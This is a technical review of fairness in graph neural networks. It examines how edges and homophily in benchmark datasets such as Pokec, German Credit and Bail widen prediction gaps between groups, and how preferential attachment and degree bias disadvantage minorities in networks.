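| Credit Defaulter | Age | 96% | 84% |
| Bail | Race | 52% | 50% |

In Bail, defendants are linked to others of their own race hardly more often than by chance. A defendant's neighbours therefore reveal very little about the defendant's race, so a GCN is unlikely to learn it by averaging over them.

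Loveland and Koutra (2024) raise another objection to these three graphs in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*. They argue that linking similar records makes most neighbourhoods alike in how often neighbours share a label. Experiments on such graphs then show little about people whose neighbourhoods are unusual.

### Recovering a deleted attribute

The averaging calculation used a feature weakly related to the sensitive attribute, not the attribute itself, so deleting the attribute would not change the result. Stopping the amplification would also require removing every feature whose mean differs between the groups, including those that help predict the label.

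Ana's group is even easier to recover when her friends disclose theirs. With two equal groups and $h = 0.95$, a guess that Ana belongs to the same group as one friend is right 95% of the time. A guess based on the majority group among three friends is right about 99% of the time, if the friends' memberships are independent once Ana's is known. With $h = 0.6$, the figures are 60% and 65%.

Dai and Wang's test on Pokec-z was harder than this because they trained their models on only 200 users whose region was known. A typical user has 18 friends, so only about one in 20 users would have a friend among the 200. The models mostly had to rely on profile features related to region. Even so, the GCN, which uses friendships, reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the MLP.

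This is a clear improvement, but much smaller than the simple calculation predicts. An AUC of 0.69 corresponds to a standardised gap of about 0.7. With about 95% of friendships on Pokec-z within a region, averaging over 18 friends should multiply that gap by nearly four, giving an AUC of about 0.97. One likely reason for the shortfall is that friends resemble each other in age and interests as well as region, so their individual differences don't cancel as independent noise would. Many users also have far fewer than 18 friends, and 200 examples may be too few to learn the best combination of features.

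In *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used artificial networks of 1,000 people and 10,000 edges to vary how strongly features reflected group membership, on a scale from 0 to 1. When edges mostly connected people in the same group (strong homophily), weakening these proxies to 0.25 left most fairness gaps for GCN-like models unchanged or only a couple of points smaller.

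### Knowing someone's group and acting on it

A representation can reveal group membership without causing unequal predictions. If group membership is unrelated to the label, it doesn't help a model predict it. But if the two are linked, even a modest difference in labels between groups can produce a large gap in predictions.

Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, and a model's only input is each applicant's group. It makes the most correct decisions by approving everyone in A and nobody in B. The groups' repayment rates differ by 20 points, but ΔSP is 100 points. If 60% of each group would repay, the best policy is to approve everyone, and ΔSP is zero even though the model still has each applicant's group as input.

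Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, proved an upper limit on the gap in predictions. For two rounds of their own modified message passing followed by a linear classifier, they show that

$$\Delta_{DP} \le \frac{L}{2}\,\|W\|\,\big(\Delta_{rep} + C\,\|\Delta\|\big).$$

Here $\Delta_{DP}$ is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, and $\Delta_{rep}$ is the distance between their average representations. $W$ holds the classifier's weights, $L$ is a constant below one, and $\Delta$ is how far the most extreme person lies from the average on each feature. If the classifier's weights are zero, $\Delta_{DP}$ is zero whatever the representations contain.

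An upper limit doesn't establish that minimising $\Delta_{rep}$ is equivalent to minimising the gap in predictions, although Zhu and colleagues describe it that way. The constant $C$ is about ten for large groups, so the second term can easily outweigh the first. When it does, bringing the groups' average representations together may hardly lower the limit.

Loveland and Koutra analysed a case in which the model does act on group membership. In their training data, everyone in group 0 has label 0 and everyone in group 1 has label 1, so the model cannot tell whether group or label matters. They then compare two new people who both have label 0 but belong to different groups. With one linear layer and $d$ neighbours each, the expected difference in their scores for the correct label is

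$$\frac{\mu_s^2\, k\,\big(1 + d(2h + 2\alpha - 1)\big)}{n\,\big(1 + d(2h-1)\big)\,(\mu_l^2 + \mu_s^2)}.$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ training examples come from group 0, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_l$ measure how strongly the features reveal group and label. The share of similar neighbours is $h$ in training and $h + \alpha$ for the two new people. The derivation assumes that neighbours who share a person's label also share that person's group, and that all other neighbours differ in both.

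The next table takes $d = 16$, $h = 0.8$, $\mu_s = \mu_l$ and equal numbers of training examples from each group.

| Similar neighbours of the two new people | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 |
| 80%, as in training | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 20% | −0.20 |

Loveland and Koutra's formula supports the claim that a model trained on a biased sample treats people differently depending on who surrounds them. It doesn't quite support their conclusion that unequal treatment arises when people's neighbourhoods differ from those in training, and grows with that difference. The formula gives a gap of 0.25 even when the neighbourhoods match those in training, and the gap almost disappears when the neighbourhoods are evenly mixed.

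In three real networks, they also trained models on people with common kinds of neighbourhood and tested them on people with rarer ones. On a crowdsourcing platform, ΔSP minus the MLP's gap was on average 8.6 points higher than in an ordinary test. It was 13.6 points higher on a new sample from Pokec and 3.4 points lower on a Facebook network.

On Pokec, where the task was to predict occupation and gender was the sensitive attribute, the GCN was fairer than the MLP in both tests. Its ΔSP was 34 points lower than the MLP's in the ordinary test, but only 22 points lower in the test on people with unusual neighbourhoods. Message passing can therefore reduce a gap between groups.

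Loveland and colleagues set homophily by group and by label separately in their artificial networks. They compared GCN-like models with designs that keep a person's own features separate from her neighbours'. The GCN-like models had larger gaps in almost every kind of neighbourhood. The difference was greatest where the two kinds of homophily differed most, with the GCN-like models 18% worse on ΔSP and 35% worse on ΔEO than the other designs.

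These gaps appeared even in networks where group and label were unrelated. Loveland and colleagues describe the features as carrying information about group but none about label, so the models may have learned chance associations from about 500 training examples. Small samples also inflate the measured gaps. The analysis divided a test set of about 250 people by type of neighbourhood. If one type included 25 people from each group, random guessing alone would produce an average ΔSP of about 11 points. Chance affects both designs, so the comparison between them is more informative than the size of either gap.

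### An experiment with ten types of edge

Qian and colleagues tested the effect of edges more directly by building networks in which they controlled who linked to whom. Each person belonged to one of two groups and had one of two labels, which gives four combinations. An edge can join two people with the same combination or with different ones, so there are ten types of edge. They expected edges between people with the same label to raise accuracy for the combinations those edges join, and edges between people with different labels to lower it.

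They used this scheme to create two networks of 5,000 people, Syn-1 and Syn-2. The features contain noisy information about both label and group, so even an MLP, which doesn't use the connections, gets some information about group.

| Network | Model | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | MLP | 78.8% | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Syn-1 | GCN | 87.0% | 11.0 | 10.4 |
| Syn-2 | MLP | 71.0% | 10.5 | 7.6 |
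| Syn-2 | GCN | 79.0% | 22.0 | 24.1 |

In Syn-1 the four combinations of group and label are equally likely, so the two are unrelated. The edges made the GCN more accurate but also raised ΔSP by about nine points. The published edge probabilities suggest why. The next table gives the expected number of neighbours for each combination. The two accuracy figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported ΔEO.

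| Group and label | Neighbours | Neighbours with the same label | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, negative | 17 | 71% | 81.9% | 95.4% |
| Group 0, positive | 11 | 67% | about 81% | about 82% |
| Group 1, negative | 11 | 66% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Group 1, positive | 15 | 68% | 76.3% | 92.3% |

All four combinations of group and label have a similar mix of labels around them, but two have more neighbours, and those two gained far more accuracy. As a result, the GCN gave a positive prediction to 5% of the negatives in group 0 and 21% of those in group 1. It also correctly identified a larger share of the positives in group 1. Both differences raise group 1's rate of positive predictions. The gap in Syn-1 therefore probably comes more from unequal numbers of neighbours than from the GCN inferring people's groups.

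In Syn-2, group and label are related. About 56% of group 0 and 45% of group 1 are positive, a difference of 12 points. The MLP's ΔSP is close to this, but the GCN's is nearly twice as large. Better accuracy can't explain the larger gap, because a perfect model would have a ΔSP of 12 and a ΔEO of zero. The gain in accuracy was also uneven, since accuracy for positive people in group 1 fell from 65.6% to 64.4%.

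Syn-2 also fits the averaging calculation. About 72% of its edges connect nodes in the same group, and 62% connect nodes with the same label. By the GCN formula, one layer should make groups about 2.0 times easier to separate but labels only 1.2 times. In Syn-1 the shares are 68% and 69%, and both factors are about 1.6. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that every node has the same number of neighbours. Qian and colleagues chose the edge probabilities so that the graphs would both improve accuracy and increase bias, so we can't infer from these two networks how often real ones do both.

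## How much of the unfairness on these datasets comes from the edges?

In 2021, Dai and Wang compared an MLP with a GCN on the three networks of real ties to see what the edges contribute. In 2024, Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison and added the three similarity graphs. The figures below are averages over five runs, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | Study | Accuracy, MLP | Accuracy, GCN | ΔSP, MLP | ΔSP, GCN | ΔEO, MLP | ΔEO, GCN |
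|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Dai and Wang | 65.3 | 70.2 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-z | Qian and colleagues | 65.2 | 69.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Pokec-n | Dai and Wang | 63.1 | 70.5 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 12.8 |
| Pokec-n | Qian and colleagues | 67.4 | 70.2 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| NBA | Dai and Wang | 63.6 | 71.2 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 17.8 |
| NBA | Qian and colleagues | 67.3 | 72.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
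| German Credit | Qian and colleagues | 71.4 | 71.5 | 7.3 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 28.8 |
| Bail | Qian and colleagues | 88.1 | 84.5 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Credit Defaulter | Qian and colleagues | 76.9 | 73.6 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 9.6 |

The GCN has the larger ΔSP in eight of the nine rows, by about 1 to 29 points, but some of the largest increases have little to do with edges.

### Real ties on Pokec and Twitter

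Dai and Wang found that ΔSP rose by about six points from an MLP to a GCN on both Pokec graphs. Qian and colleagues found a rise of 2.0 points on Pokec-z and 1.3 on Pokec-n. Their rise was smaller on Pokec-z mainly because their GCN had half the ΔSP of Dai and Wang's. On Pokec-n, it was smaller mainly because their MLP had twice the ΔSP of Dai and Wang's, and that MLP was also four points more accurate. Part of the rise that Dai and Wang found on Pokec-n therefore probably came from comparing a good GCN with a weak MLP.

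The two set-ups use copies of the data with different numbers of features. They also differ in tuning, as Qian and colleagues searched over the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings separately for each model.

They also used an unusual rule for choosing which version of a model to report. A neural network's predictions change with each pass through its training data. Qian and colleagues considered only the passes after which accuracy, AUC and F1 on held-out data were within 10% of their best values, and chose the one with the lowest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. (F1 combines the share of positives that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.) This rule favors fairer models, which is a reason to expect smaller gaps in their results. Because the features, tuning and selection rule all changed together, we can't tell how much each mattered.

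The smaller increases could also be due to chance. If the test set has about 3,400 users, half of those with both a label and a region in Sasaki's large copy of Pokec-z, ΔSP has a standard error of nearly two points. Both models classify the same people, so the difference between them has a smaller standard error, but a rise of 1.3 points could still easily be noise. ΔEO gives somewhat stronger evidence, since it rose by about three points on both graphs even in Qian and colleagues' version.

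Edges can widen a gap even without message passing. Dai and Wang trained another MLP on each user's profile and a list of numbers describing the user's position in the network. They learned these numbers with DeepWalk, which takes random walks along the edges and gives similar numbers to people who often appear on the same walks. This MLP had a ΔSP of 6.9 points on Pokec-z, about halfway between the plain MLP and the GCN. On Pokec-n its ΔSP was 8.7 points, most of the way from the plain MLP's to the GCN's 9.6. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from what friendships reveal about users, which a model could still pick up without averaging over neighbours.

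On the NBA dataset, ΔSP rises in one study and falls in the other. The standard error is about eight points because the test set is so small, so neither result is strong evidence.

### Similarity graphs and a hidden constant classifier

On the similarity graphs, the MLP is more accurate than the GCN on Bail and Credit Defaulter and about as accurate on German Credit. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) had already reported that an MLP does well on Bail and Credit Defaulter, and attributed this to researchers having built the edges from the features. The MLP also has a far lower ΔSP on all three datasets, but these differences are misleading, most of all on Credit Defaulter.

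Qian and colleagues report a mean ΔSP of 2.26 points for the MLP there, with a standard deviation of 4.51 over five runs. The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers is at most twice their mean (dividing by five, as common software does), and it reaches that limit only when four of them are zero. ΔEO has the same pattern, with a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 3.56. Both gaps were therefore almost certainly zero in four of the five runs, as they would be if the model gave everyone the same prediction.

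The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Four runs at 77.88% and one at 73.03% would produce the mean of 76.91% and standard deviation of 1.94, and 77.88% is exactly the share of clients who did not default. The MLP therefore predicted no defaults in four of the runs. In the remaining run, its ΔSP was about 11.3 points and its ΔEO about 8.9, almost the same as the GCN's 11.5 and 9.6. One run is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the edges widened the gap.

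The selection rule probably caused this. A constant classifier has no gap, and when 78% of people share a label it also has good accuracy, so the rule selects it over a model that distinguishes between people. AUC avoids the problem because it depends only on how a model ranks people. The MLP still had the better AUC, at 71.4 against 67.6, so the edges do seem to have made the predictions worse.

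If 70% of the German Credit test set are good risks, as in the full data, the reported accuracy and F1 imply that the MLP accepted about 92% of applicants and the GCN about 72%. A model that accepts nearly everyone cannot have a very large ΔSP. Even if the MLP had rejected only people in the smaller gender group, its gap would have been about 27 points, compared with the GCN's 37. Some of the difference between the models therefore comes from the MLP's higher acceptance rate. The GCN's gap is still much larger than the gap in the labels, where 72% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller one are good risks.

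On Bail, 41% of one racial group and 34% of the other belong to the positive class. A perfect model would therefore have a ΔSP of 7.5 points, almost the same as the GCN. The MLP has a ΔSP of only 0.8 because it misses positives more often in the group that has more of them. The two models have nearly the same ΔEO, so by that measure the edges in Bail add no unfairness.

German Credit is the clearest case of edges widening a gap. Researchers drew those edges using a rule, so the increase comes from that rule and not from any relationship between borrowers.

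Zhu and colleagues measured similar gaps for a GCN, with a ΔSP of 35 points on German Credit, 13 on Credit Defaulter and 7 on Bail. Suhang Wang is an author of all three papers, so this isn't a fully independent check. They also tested their own model, which adds each person's own features back in at every round of message passing, with parts removed. Without the averaging over neighbours or the fairness correction, it had a ΔSP of 2.9 points on German Credit. Adding only the averaging raised ΔSP to 6.1 points and accuracy from 73.2% to 74.4%. The edges therefore added about three points to this model's gap, compared with a total gap of 35 points for the standard GCN.

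### What the edges sort by

It helps explain these results to compare how often edges join people with the same label and how often they join people in the same group. The next table uses Qian and colleagues' shares of each type of edge for the similarity graphs. For the other graphs, it uses counts from Dai and Wang, who did not count edges by label. The chance figures are based on each group's share of people and assume that edges link people at random.

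| Dataset | Same-group edges | Expected by chance | Same-label edges | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 80% | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| Credit Defaulter | 96% | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Bail | 52% | 50% | 78% | 53% |
| Pokec-z | 95% | 54% | – | – |
| Pokec-n | 96% | 59% | – | – |
| NBA | 73% | 61% | – | – |

The edges in German Credit tend to join people of the same recorded gender, but they join people with the same credit risk no more often than chance would. Averaging features over neighbours can therefore strengthen the signal of gender while adding almost no information about credit risk. This is consistent with the GCN being much less fair than the MLP and no more accurate.

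The reverse is true in Bail, where edges tend strongly to connect defendants with the same label but barely tend to connect defendants of the same race. The GCN still lost almost four points of accuracy there, probably because averaging each defendant's record with their neighbors' records obscures individual differences.

In Credit Defaulter, the tendency for edges to connect clients in the same age group is weaker than the table suggests. Clients in the larger age group have more edges each, and accounting for this raises the share of same-group edges expected by chance from 84% to about 91%.

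Published homophily figures conflict, so these shares need checking. Qian and colleagues give two of their ten edge types the same name, and one must be a misprint for edges between people in the second group who have different labels. With that correction, the same-group shares are close to the 81%, 97% and 52% that Zhu and colleagues report for German Credit, Credit Defaulter and Bail. Their table also wrongly lists 3,327 nodes for Credit Defaulter and 19,717 for Bail, which are the sizes of the document networks CiteSeer and PubMed.

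Sasaki's table gives very different figures, with 58% of the edges in the small Pokec-z joining users from the same region and 96% joining users with the same label. He almost certainly swapped the two columns, because 96% is close to Dai and Wang's share for region and hard to believe for the label. If 96% of friendships joined users in the same class, copying one friend's class would be right 96% of the time, yet his GCN was right for only 69% of users.

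He seems to have swapped the rows for Bail and Credit Defaulter as well. His row for Credit Defaulter has 81% and 52%, exactly Zhu and colleagues' figures for label and race in Bail. Anyone relying on his table would conclude that region has little to do with friendships on Pokec, when nearly all of them are within a region.

### Are the edges uninformative?

Qian and colleagues conclude that the main problem with all six datasets is that their edges lack meaningful information, so graph-based methods tend to do worse than an MLP. Their results support this for the similarity graphs but contradict it for the real networks. The GCN was more accurate than the MLP by 4.2 points on Pokec-z, 2.7 on Pokec-n and 4.7 on NBA, and its AUC was higher by similar amounts.

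Part of their argument is that if the edges were informative, a GNN corrected for bias should still be more accurate than an MLP. On Pokec, GNNs corrected with the two methods they tried mostly were not. But a correction can remove useful information along with the bias, so the result may reflect a weakness in the methods.

Their argument that the real networks are of limited use for testing is stronger. If a GCN is only a point or two less fair than an MLP, the edges add little unfairness for a correction to remove, so it is hard to tell whether the correction works. They also object that merging many fields of work into two classes oversimplifies the data.

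In 2026, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues made a broader comparison using NBA, the small Pokec graphs and two similarity graphs they built by linking each person to the ten most similar others. One similarity graph came from German Credit, with age as the sensitive attribute, and the other from Compas, a table of criminal offenders labelled by whether they reoffended within two years. Averaged over all the datasets, the MLP had an accuracy of 67.4% and a ΔSP of 8.5 points, and the GCN had 66.4% and 8.6 points. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and ignores edges, was more accurate than either at 70.0%, with a ΔSP of 9.2 points. The ΔSP averages have spreads of about 10 points, so edges could still matter a good deal on a particular dataset.

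### Graphs edited with the labels

Qian and colleagues proposed new datasets in which edges would both improve predictions and increase bias. These are the two artificial networks Syn-1 and Syn-2, three datasets made by editing the similarity graphs, and two collected from Twitter.

| Dataset | Accuracy, MLP | Accuracy, GCN | ΔSP, MLP | ΔSP, GCN | ΔEO, MLP | ΔEO, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
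| New German | 71.4 | 82.1 | 7.3 | 24.5 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| New Bail | 88.1 | 92.2 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| New Credit | 76.9 | 82.6 | 2.3 | 16.9 | 1.8 | 24.3 |
| Sport | 66.9 | 95.2 | 30.4 | 81.1 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Occupation | 78.6 | 81.7 | 21.4 | 25.2 | 13.1 | 16.0 |

For New German, they deleted 4,000 edges between people in the larger gender group who had different labels. They then added 2,500 edges between people who shared both gender and label. For New Bail, they deleted 40,000 edges between defendants of different races who shared a label, and added a similar number between defendants of the same race who shared a label. For New Credit, they deleted edges between people in the larger age group who had different labels, and added none. They report deleting 30,000 edges, but their edge counts show that they deleted 300,000.

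The large gains in accuracy come from using the labels to choose the edges. In New Credit, the deletions removed nearly 90% of all edges of that type, so they must have included edges connected to people in the test set. A GCN can therefore predict a client's label partly from edges that researchers chose by looking at that label. A lender couldn't build such a graph without knowing in advance who would default.

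The edits also determine which group benefits. Within the larger age group, the share of edges that join people with the same label rose from 74% to 96%, while in the smaller group it stayed at 68%. The GCN therefore got much better information about the larger group, which probably explains its ΔEO of 24 points. Such graphs can help test whether a method removes a bias of known origin, but they are not evidence about credit or bail.

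### Athletes and professionals on Twitter

The edges in Sport and Occupation record who follows whom, so they contain information not in the features. Qian and colleagues made the features by turning users' tweets into lists of numbers with the language model BERT.

Sport contains 3,508 basketball and baseball players, and the model has to predict each player's sport without being influenced by race. Race and sport are closely linked in this dataset, since 92% of the white players but only 7% of the Black players are in baseball. A perfect model would have a ΔSP of 86 points, so the GCN's 81 is mostly a sign of accuracy. The GCN's ΔEO is lower than the MLP's, so by that measure the edges made the results fairer, although Qian and colleagues write that adding edges often makes results significantly less fair across all seven of their new datasets.

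Occupation contains 6,951 people in computer science or psychology, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Qian and colleagues started from randomly chosen users and added followers, then followers of followers, up to six layers. About 95% of the edges join people in the same field, against 56% expected by chance, and 62% join people of the same gender, against 50%. Compared with a model that ignores the edges, the GCN was 3.1 points more accurate, but its ΔSP was 3.8 points higher and its ΔEO 3.0. These differences are modest and similar to those on Pokec. Both gaps were already large without edges, so most of the unfairness comes from the tweets or the labels. About 49% of the men and 16% of the women are in computer science, so even a perfect model would have a ΔSP of 34 points.

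### Families in knowledge graphs

Sasaki instead extracted people from YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, which are large databases of facts known as knowledge graphs. An edge is a relationship such as parent and child or brother and sister. In YAGO and DBpedia, the model has to distinguish people in politics, government, education or academia from people in arts and entertainment, and the sensitive attribute is whether they come from a Western country. In Wikidata, the model has to identify politicians, and the sensitive attribute is gender.

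The graphs are much larger than most of the older ones, with up to 1.1 million people in Wikidata. Many of these people lack a label or a group, and in DBpedia only 3,257 of 152,035 have both. Sasaki found that more accurate models were usually less fair on these graphs. In Wikidata, for example, AUC and ΔSP had a correlation of 0.87 across methods and settings, compared with 0.22 and 0.38 on the small Pokec graphs.

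In Wikidata, the labels alone could account for much of this. About 77% of the men and 21% of the women with known values are politicians, so any model that gets better at finding politicians will tend to have a larger ΔSP. Sasaki's plain GCN had a ΔSP of only 2 points, but its accuracy was 67.1%, and calling everyone a politician would get about 66.8%. The two most accurate methods in the same test reached 72% and 73%, with a ΔSP of about 20 points. On DBpedia, the plain GCN was 55% accurate, worse than the 61% it would get by giving everyone the same label.

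YAGO is more interesting for the study of bias because its labels can't explain the size of the GCN's fairness gaps. The share of people in politics, government, education or academia differs by only about 2 points between the two groups, yet the GCN had a ΔSP of 24 points and a ΔEO of 33. However, Sasaki did not train an MLP on any of the graphs, so the gaps could come from the family ties or from the other facts recorded about each person.

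### Which datasets researchers use now

Few researchers have adopted the replacement datasets. *Grad2Fair* (2026) tests its method on Bail, Credit Defaulter and the two Pokec graphs, all of which it calls real-world datasets, and on three artificial datasets of its own. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) uses NBA, German Credit and Pokec, and lists the sensitive attribute in NBA as race, although it is nationality. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* also uses older graphs, which it needed to reproduce an earlier study. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues adopted Sasaki's small versions of Pokec but not his knowledge graphs.

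Some papers offer no evidence about real ties. *MAPPING* (2024) uses only the similarity graphs German Credit, Bail and Credit Defaulter, and describes them as real-world. Liu and colleagues write that they connected NBA players who had similar playing statistics. If so, they replaced a real network with a similarity graph of the same name.

In *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, a plan for a doctoral project, Nasiri (2025) repeats Qian and colleagues' criticism and intends to use their method to generate data. The plan also lists German Credit and Credit Defaulter among the datasets the project could use.

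## How do unequal patterns of connection arise, and what do they do?

Pokec users and the players in the NBA dataset formed their ties before anyone trained a model on them. When people follow simple rules about whom to link to, one group can end up with fewer ties than another and include very few of the best-connected people. This inequality affects how visible the group's members are, how accurately a GNN classifies them and whom a platform recommends.

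### A network that grows one person at a time

In many networks, people who already have many ties attract most of the new ones, a tendency called preferential attachment. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2017), in *Visibility of minorities in social networks*, combined it with homophily in a simple model. People join one at a time, and each newcomer forms a fixed number of ties. The chance that newcomer $j$ links to person $i$ is

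$$P_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}\,k_i}{\sum_l w_{lj}\,k_l},$$

where $k_i$ is person $i$'s degree. The weight $w_{ij}$ is $w$ if the two belong to the same group and $1-w$ if they don't, so groups make no difference when $w$ is 0.5.

Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population and $w$ is 0.8, so a newcomer is four times as likely to connect to someone in her own group as to an equally popular person in the other group. For a large network, the model's equations give the minority about 16% of all ties, counting each edge once for each person it joins. A majority newcomer gives the minority a weight of 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 and her own group 0.8 × 84 = 67.2, so only about 5% of her ties go to the minority. A minority newcomer gives her own group 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 and the majority 0.2 × 84 = 16.8, so more than half of her ties go to the majority, even though she prefers her own group just as strongly.

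On average, a minority member has about 77% as many ties as a majority member. The gap is much larger among the members with the most ties, because early advantages compound. Once the network has grown to 100 times its size when a person joined, a minority member has about six times the ties she started with, and a majority member has about eleven times. The next table is derived from these growth rates.

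| Ties, relative to a newcomer's | Minority share of people with at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 times | 20% |
| 2 times | 13% |
| 5 times | 8% |
| 10 times | 5% |
| 100 times | 1% |

This pattern, in which a group's share keeps shrinking towards the top, is called a glass ceiling. Avin and colleagues (2015) analysed it in *Homophily and the glass ceiling effect in social networks*. In their model, a newcomer who picks someone from the other group sometimes drops that choice and tries again. *Mutual Information Measure for Glass Ceiling Effect in Preferential Attachment Models* (2023) summarises their result: the effect occurs if and only if there is a minority, homophily and preferential attachment. The average number of ties can differ between groups even without preferential attachment. If newcomers in the 20% example ignored popularity, the minority would still hold only about 17%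 of ties.

Karimi and colleagues write that homophily penalises the minority for its own behaviour, but their equations point to the majority's preferences. They allow each group its own value of $w$:

| Who prefers their own group ($w = 0.8$) | Minority share of ties |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% |
| Only the majority | 13% |
| Both groups | 16% |
| Only the minority | 27% |

In this model, a minority gains when its members link to each other and loses when majority members link to each other. But *Stronger together?* (2024), which uses another model, finds that stronger homophily within a minority lowers its visibility when the minority is below 25% of the network. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether minorities would do better to form ties outside their own group. CSH, a research institute in Vienna, describes two remedies from later work by some of the same researchers: minority members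 could form more ties, or the majority could form more ties with them.

Strong separation can also remove the gap. If $w$ is 1 for everyone, the groups form two separate networks and the minority again holds 20% of all ties. If $w$ is 0, every edge joins the two groups and the minority holds half of all ties.

Karimi and colleagues compared the model with three real networks. The first contained 1,853 physics papers on two topics, with citations mostly staying within a topic. The smaller topic made up 38% of the papers but a far smaller share of the best-connected ones. In the second, a network of 280,200 computer scientists, 23% of them women, $w$ was only about 0.56 for women and 0.57 for men, and women's share of the top ranks was close to their share of the population or somewhat below it. The third network linked sex workers with their clients. Clients were 40% of the network and were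 overrepresented at the top, but every edge in this network joins a client to a sex worker, so clients have half of all edge ends by definition.

Stoica (2023), in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks*, gives a similar example from about 400,000 mentors and students in computer science, 21% of them women. Female mentors had 4.60 ties on average and male mentors 5.25. The model predicts a gap in this direction, but longer careers among men could also produce it.

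### Women on Instagram

Women can also lose visibility where they are the majority. Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau studied about 550,000 Instagram users, 54% of them women, in *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks* (2018). An edge meant that one user had liked or commented on another's photos. The data predate Instagram's account suggestions, so those suggestions had not shaped these ties.

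The researchers then calculated whom two common algorithms would recommend. The Adamic-Adar index scores two people by their shared contacts, giving more weight to contacts with few ties. The other takes a two-step random walk, from a user to one of her contacts and then to one of that contact's contacts. *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018) reports the results.

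| Users | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the data | 54% |
| At least 10 connections | 48% |
| Recommended at least 10 times, random walk | 30% |
| Recommended at least 10 times, Adamic-Adar | 36% |
| Top 0.1% by recommendations, random walk | 28% |
| Top 0.1% by recommendations, Adamic-Adar | 26% |

Martineau describes some of these figures as the percentage of women who reached a level. They make more sense as women's share of everyone who reached it, because her figures for users with at least ten connections, 52% for men and 48% for women, add up to 100%. She also writes that women were 54% of the 0.1% of users with the most engagement. This is probably a mistake, because 54% is women's share of the whole dataset, and the paper's chart shows women underrepresented among the most engaged users.

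The researchers attribute the gap to unequal homophily. Men were 1.2 times as likely to engage with other men as with women, while women were 1.1 times as likely to engage with other women as with men. Under Karimi and colleagues' equations, preferences of that size would give women about 53% of all ties and make them about half of the people with ten times as many ties as a newcomer. Unequal homophily can therefore produce such a gap, though a fairly small one.

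A reader of *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), The Morning Paper's summary of the study, objected that people follow accounts because they like the pictures. According to the summary, the difference in homophily remained after the researchers controlled for how much content people produced, but that control doesn't rule out differences in how appealing the content was. The objection is weaker against the finding about algorithms, because both algorithms worked from the same ties and women's share still fell from 48% to 36% or 30%. These figures show whom the algorithms would have recommended, and nobody in the study had a chance to accept or ignore the suggestions.

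### Fewer ties and less accurate predictions

Having few ties can also make a GNN's predictions about a person less accurate, which researchers call degree bias. Subramonian and colleagues found that 21 of the 38 papers they surveyed blamed neighbourhoods that contain too little information or too much noise. Their own theorem supports this explanation. For a simplified GNN with $L$ layers that takes plain averages over neighbours, the quantity $R$, which limits the chance of error to $1/(1+R)$, satisfies

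$$R \ge \frac{\big(\sum_{l=0}^{L}\beta^{(l)}\big)^2}{M(L+1)\sum_{l=0}^{L}\alpha^{(l)}}.$$

$\beta^{(l)}$ measures how strongly the people $l$ steps away indicate the right label on average, and $M$ is an upper limit on the noise from each person. The collision probability $\alpha^{(l)}$ is the chance that two random walks of $l$ steps from the same person end at the same place, which is high when the walks can reach few places.

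Having a well-connected friend lowers the limit on the chance of error, but having more friends of one's own lowers it more. Suppose Ana has one friend, who has one other friend. Two walks from Ana always end together after zero steps or one step, and half the time after two, so the collision probabilities sum to 2.5. If Ana's friend instead has 50 friends, including Ana, the sum is 2.02. If Ana has ten friends, each with nine other friends and no overlap, it is about 1.12. With the same $\beta$ values throughout, the limit is 33% in the first case, 29% in the second and 18% in the third.

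The cause differs slightly in a standard GCN, which divides by the square roots of both people's degrees. People with few ties then get representations closer to the boundary between labels, where a small error can change the prediction. The model may also learn about them more slowly. In the simplified version, the maximum change in a person's loss from one training step is proportional to the square root of her degree, other things being equal, so the maximum for someone with four ties is a fifth of that for someone with 100. This matters mainly when training stops early, because with enough training the models reached their highest possible accuracy on the training data, often close to 100%.

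Subramonian and colleagues' tests on eight networks mostly agree with the theory. In the six where linked nodes tend to share a label, nodes with more ties generally had lower test loss. In the other two, Chameleon and Squirrel, links often join nodes with different labels, so extra neighbours help little in predicting a node's label, and the researchers found no clear degree bias.

Degree bias becomes a gap between groups when one group has fewer ties. This happens in the 20% example, and in similarity graphs when one group's records have fewer close matches, as in Credit Defaulter, where clients in the smaller age group have fewer edges each. But a difference in average degree may matter little if everyone has plenty of ties. If each newcomer in the 20% example forms five ties, minority members average about 8 and majority members about 10.5. Under the one-layer limit, where someone with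 one neighbour has at most a 20% chance of error, someone with the average number of ties for their group has at most a 12.3% chance in the minority and 12.0% in the majority.

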